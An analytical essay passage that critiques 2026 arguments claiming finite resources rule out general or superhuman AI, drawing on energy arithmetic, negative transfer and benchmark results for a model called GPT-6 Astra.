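Goldfeder and colleagues argue in a few lines of their 2026 paper that finite energy favours specialists. If a system spreads its energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each approaches zero, so they conclude that a definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable is not feasible.

The arithmetic is correct if every task gets an equal share. A budget of 1,000 kilowatt-hours then provides 100 kilowatt-hours for each of ten tasks, 0.001 for each of a million, and zero for each of infinitely many.

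But the shares do not have to be equal. A system could spend half its budget on the first task, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. The tenth task then gets almost one kilowatt-hour, every task on the endless list gets some energy, and the total never exceeds 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Levin's universal search divides its computing time among programs in this way. Tasks far down the list get very little energy, so the method works well only if the tasks that matter are near the top, which turns the energy argument into another argument about priors.

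Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence weights environments unequally for a related reason. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the measure as infeasible because no finite system could have strong ability in every computable environment. But the measure is a weighted score, so one agent can score higher than another without doing well in every environment.

The argument also assumes that the energy used to learn one task doesn't help with any other. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks takes 100 kilowatt-hours to learn from scratch, but 99 of those are used to learn skills that all the tasks require, such as reading. Training 1,000 separate specialists would take 100,000 kilowatt-hours. A system that learned the shared skills once would need only 99 + 1,000 = 1,099. So 1,100 kilowatt-hours would be enough to train either one system that does all 1,000 tasks or 11 specialists that do one each.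 If the tasks had nothing in common, a system that covered them all would need the full 100,000. Whether specialists are a better use of limited energy therefore depends on how much real tasks overlap, which is an empirical question.

Finally, the argument concerns a system that prepares for every task in advance. People mostly learn a skill when they need it, and a system that does the same spends resources only on the tasks that come up, which will always be finite in number. Goldfeder and colleagues recognise this, because they recommend judging AI by how fast it adapts to new tasks instead of by what it can already do.

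### Why this is not the no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues introduce the energy argument as another way to frame Wolpert and Macready's theorem, but the two are almost opposites. The energy argument works only if concentrating energy on a task improves the result, which requires the task to have a pattern to find. Averaged uniformly over all possible labelings, a specialist that spends all its energy on one set of unseen labels does no better than chance. The theorem would hold even with unlimited energy, and energy would still be scarce if every problem had a pattern.

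The same systems can rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of cost. ARC-AGI-3, the third in Chollet's series of tests, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and each action is roughly like a function evaluation, because it reveals one more fact about the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's general-purpose model of September 2026 with about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among people who completed it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

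The result is the opposite for energy. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. Running Astra for the test cost $17,332, which would pay for the brain power of about 26 million attempts. This comparison overstates the model's disadvantage, because its price covers hardware and much else besides electricity, and the human players were paid about $13 per game. Even so, the model learned from much less experience at far greater expense, and a theorem that counts only evaluations leaves out that expense.

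### A thousand specialists in one system

The resources that breadth requires are easiest to see in a system that simply stores many specialists. If it stores 1,000 specialists of one gigabyte each, picking one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information.

| | One specialist | 1,000 specialists in one system |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1 gigabyte | 1,000 gigabytes |
| Training, if they share nothing | 1 unit | 1,000 units |
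| Information needed to choose | None | About 10 bits |
| Computing per question | One run | One run, plus the choice |

The combined system answers each question as well as the right specialist would, as long as it picks that specialist. It takes 1,000 times the resources to train and store, but hardly any more to use.

The question itself often provides the 10 bits because it identifies the task, such as predicting how a protein folds. If nothing identifies the task, the system has to learn from feedback which specialist to follow. Under the bound for meta-induction, its total loss over 10,000 rounds of prediction would be at most 186 more than that of the best of the 1,000 specialists, an average of about 0.02 a round.

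The trade-off arises when capacity is fixed. If a thousand specialists have to fit into one gigabyte, each gets only a megabyte unless they can share parameters. Sharing can help, but it can also do harm, which is called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that negative transfer occurs when tasks compete for room in a network or push its parameters in opposite directions.

In the simplest case of negative transfer, a network has one parameter, whose ideal value is 0 for task A and 1 for task B. The error on each task is the squared difference between the parameter and that task's ideal value. Two separate networks would each have zero error. If one network must do both tasks and they matter equally, the best value is one half, which gives each task an error of 1/4. The conflict disappears if the network also receives one bit identifying the task, because it can then output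 0 for A and 1 for B. Negative transfer comes from too little capacity or too little information about the task, and engineers can often supply more of both.

Many large models use a version of this solution. They contain groups of parameters known as experts, and a small component sends each piece of input to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues regard such routing as a technological acknowledgement that uniform generality does not work. They write that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization". This exception undermines most of their argument, because if a single system may specialise internally, then specialisation is a way of achieving generality. The remaining question is what resources this requires.

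Their argument from planning has a similar gap. Many standard planning problems are intractable in the worst case, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an agent should restrict the environments and goals it has to handle. A general agent can make these restrictions one task at a time, by recognising that the current problem is, say, a delivery route and then using a method made for routes.

### Specialists and generalists in practice

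AlphaFold is the paper's leading example of a successful specialist. Its designers chose the data, training and network structure for one scientific task, and in 2021 it set a new standard of accuracy. This result is good evidence that specialising can work well. But it does not show that a general system with the same data and computing power would have done worse, because nobody ran that comparison.

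General models have since achieved top scores on some very hard tests. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. The model also writes software and operates a computer. A mathematics specialist could score at most two percentage points higher on that test, so breadth has lowered the model's score very little, though a specialist might have reached the same score with fewer resources.

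Astra also builds specialists, much as Byrnes described. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. For more complicated games, it wrote small software libraries.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a single resource, memory between requests, can matter. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In another, it keeps its internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. At the highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the first and 98.6% in the second, and its best score, 99.9%, came in the second at a lower effort setting. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, outside researchers objected that the higher scores depend on special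 software rather than general intelligence. Still, the result shows that the limit in the standard set-up came from what the model could retain between requests, not from what it had learned in training. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

Robotics gives a more direct comparison, because specialised models already exist. Astra briefly had the highest average score on RoboDojo, a simulated test of 42 tasks, ahead of models made for controlling robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra was excellent at tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but poor at tasks that need precision, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths.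 Adding a couple more precision tasks to the test might have put one of them first.

A robot also has to act in time. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra pauses for seconds before each movement and is far too large to run on board. LeCun has limits like these in mind, and they give small specialised models an advantage. Researchers disagree about whether that advantage will last. One told the site that a single large model could become good at both reasoning and movement, while another expected robots to keep a small local model in case their internet connection failed.

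On 25 November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis released a harder test, in which language models write code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice runs per task and was then tested with new room layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. With partial credit it averaged 71.0 points, against 57.5 for the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack.

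The paper's joke about proteins and laundry is half right so far, since general models are still very bad at laundry. But the test included no specialised robot model, so it does not show that breadth is the reason. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the company Robocurve gave an Astra model better control tools and changed nothing else. The model then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five in ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts are very few, but the controls seem to have caused at least some of the difficulty.

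Vision is similarly uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides human visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra was the best model at 11 of them and tied for best at 3, but other models beat it at the remaining 7. Before Astra joined the comparison, all eight models tested had failed the same 16% of the questions on all three tries. For counting questions, the figure was 62%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about images, sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. It attributed 53% to visual perception, 41% to missing something the image only implied, and 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

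These are blind spots in Goldfeder and colleagues' sense, and they do not match human ones. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, people correctly answered 71.3% of questions such as how many objects are within a given distance. Astra, which has no component designed for geometry, correctly answered 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. *FlowBench* could not determine whether scale, data or something else was responsible for Astra's score.

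The same uncertainty affects the failures. If a model counts badly because it uses so much of its capacity for other tasks, a specialist of the same size with the same training effort should count better. If the cause is a lack of suitable training data, a general model could improve at counting without getting worse at anything else. None of these tests makes the comparison needed to distinguish the two explanations.

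### Generality relative to a set of tasks

RoboDojo's ranking changes with the mix of tasks, and *The Relativity of AGI* makes a formal argument about this kind of dependence. The paper, by Angshul Majumdar, defines general intelligence as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a scoring method and a resource budget. Its requirements include breadth, adaptation to new tasks, transfer from old ones, and tool use. An agent can meet these requirements under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. Majumdar concludes that it has no definite meaning to call a system generally intelligent without specifying the distribution.

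It is reasonable to ask precisely which tasks superintelligence would cover, and the question can be answered. The definition "far beyond the best humans in nearly every field" is vague, but it refers to fields that people work in, not to all possible tasks.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a general agent fail, but the proof does not support this. Suppose an agent must succeed on at least 95% of tasks and currently succeeds on 99%. If the new distribution replaces some of the old tasks with one that the agent always fails, it must replace more than about 4% of them before the agent drops below 95%. Majumdar's theorem requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate, which here is 5%. Only an agent already at the 95% minimum could fail after an arbitrarily small change.

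The paper's last result is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is generally intelligent. Majumdar infers that an AI cannot improve itself by certifying that each successor is general. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever. With a finite set of tasks and a fixed budget, a tester can run the agent on every task until the budget runs out. An AI could also improve itself without certainty by testing its successors on a sample of tasks, as engineers already do when choosing between models.

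### Complex systems without adequate models

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the stronger conclusion that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, that human intelligence comes from a complex system interacting with other complex systems, and that nobody can adequately model such systems. Their argument does not rely on the no-free-lunch theorems.

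Landgrebe and Smith's main technical idea is ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if one long run has the same average as many separate runs. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble, borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round and has about half a percent of the original stake left after 100 rounds. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic in a far less tractable way, and that training data therefore never represent the situations a machine will encounter later.

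One reply is that brains are physical systems and a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the claim about simulation is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the exact state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This seems a sound objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but a machine can match people at a task without modelling a person, as chess programs do when they beat Magnus Carlsen.

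The worry about training data is a form of Hume's problem of induction, which affects people too. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and as strict materialists they accept that a physical system can do this. Evolution produced that system without a mathematical model of it. Engineers also train networks without first writing down a model of the task, so Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that engineers cannot build another such system.

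Landgrebe and Smith expect tests with new, unpublished material to show that machines cannot handle anything absent from their training. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are evidence against this, though the games are much simpler than the open-ended settings Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. The two also give evidence that benchmarks can mislead. OpenAI checked 138 programming problems that a strong model had struggled with and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks do not prove general intelligence impossible.

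### What LeCun concedes

LeCun does not think that specialisation keeps machines below the human level. In slides for an earlier talk, he wrote that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain where humans are intelligent. The 2026 paper recommends replacing general intelligence as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning an AI that could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and could also learn useful tasks that they cannot.

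LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree mainly about the word "general" and about how to build such a machine. LeCun called predictions of general intelligence within a year or two "completely delusional", and he and his co-authors doubt that language models will get there, partly because errors accumulate. If each step has a chance *e* of going wrong, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For a 1% error rate and 500 steps, that is about 0.7%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. In the maze game, Astra wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened, which can catch errors before they accumulate.

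LeCun also denies that a more intelligent machine would want to dominate people. This is a claim about motives, and limits on a machine's resources don't affect whether it is true.

An AI that met the paper's definition, and had time to adapt to each field, would outperform people in all of them, and would be superintelligent if the margins were large enough. The definition allows more than one network, and Goldfeder and colleagues would prefer a collection of specialised modules. Limited resources affect how much such a collection would cost, how quickly it could learn a new field and how many copies could run at once. Getting the modules to work together may be the harder engineering problem, because designing a drug or running a company draws on many fields at the same time.
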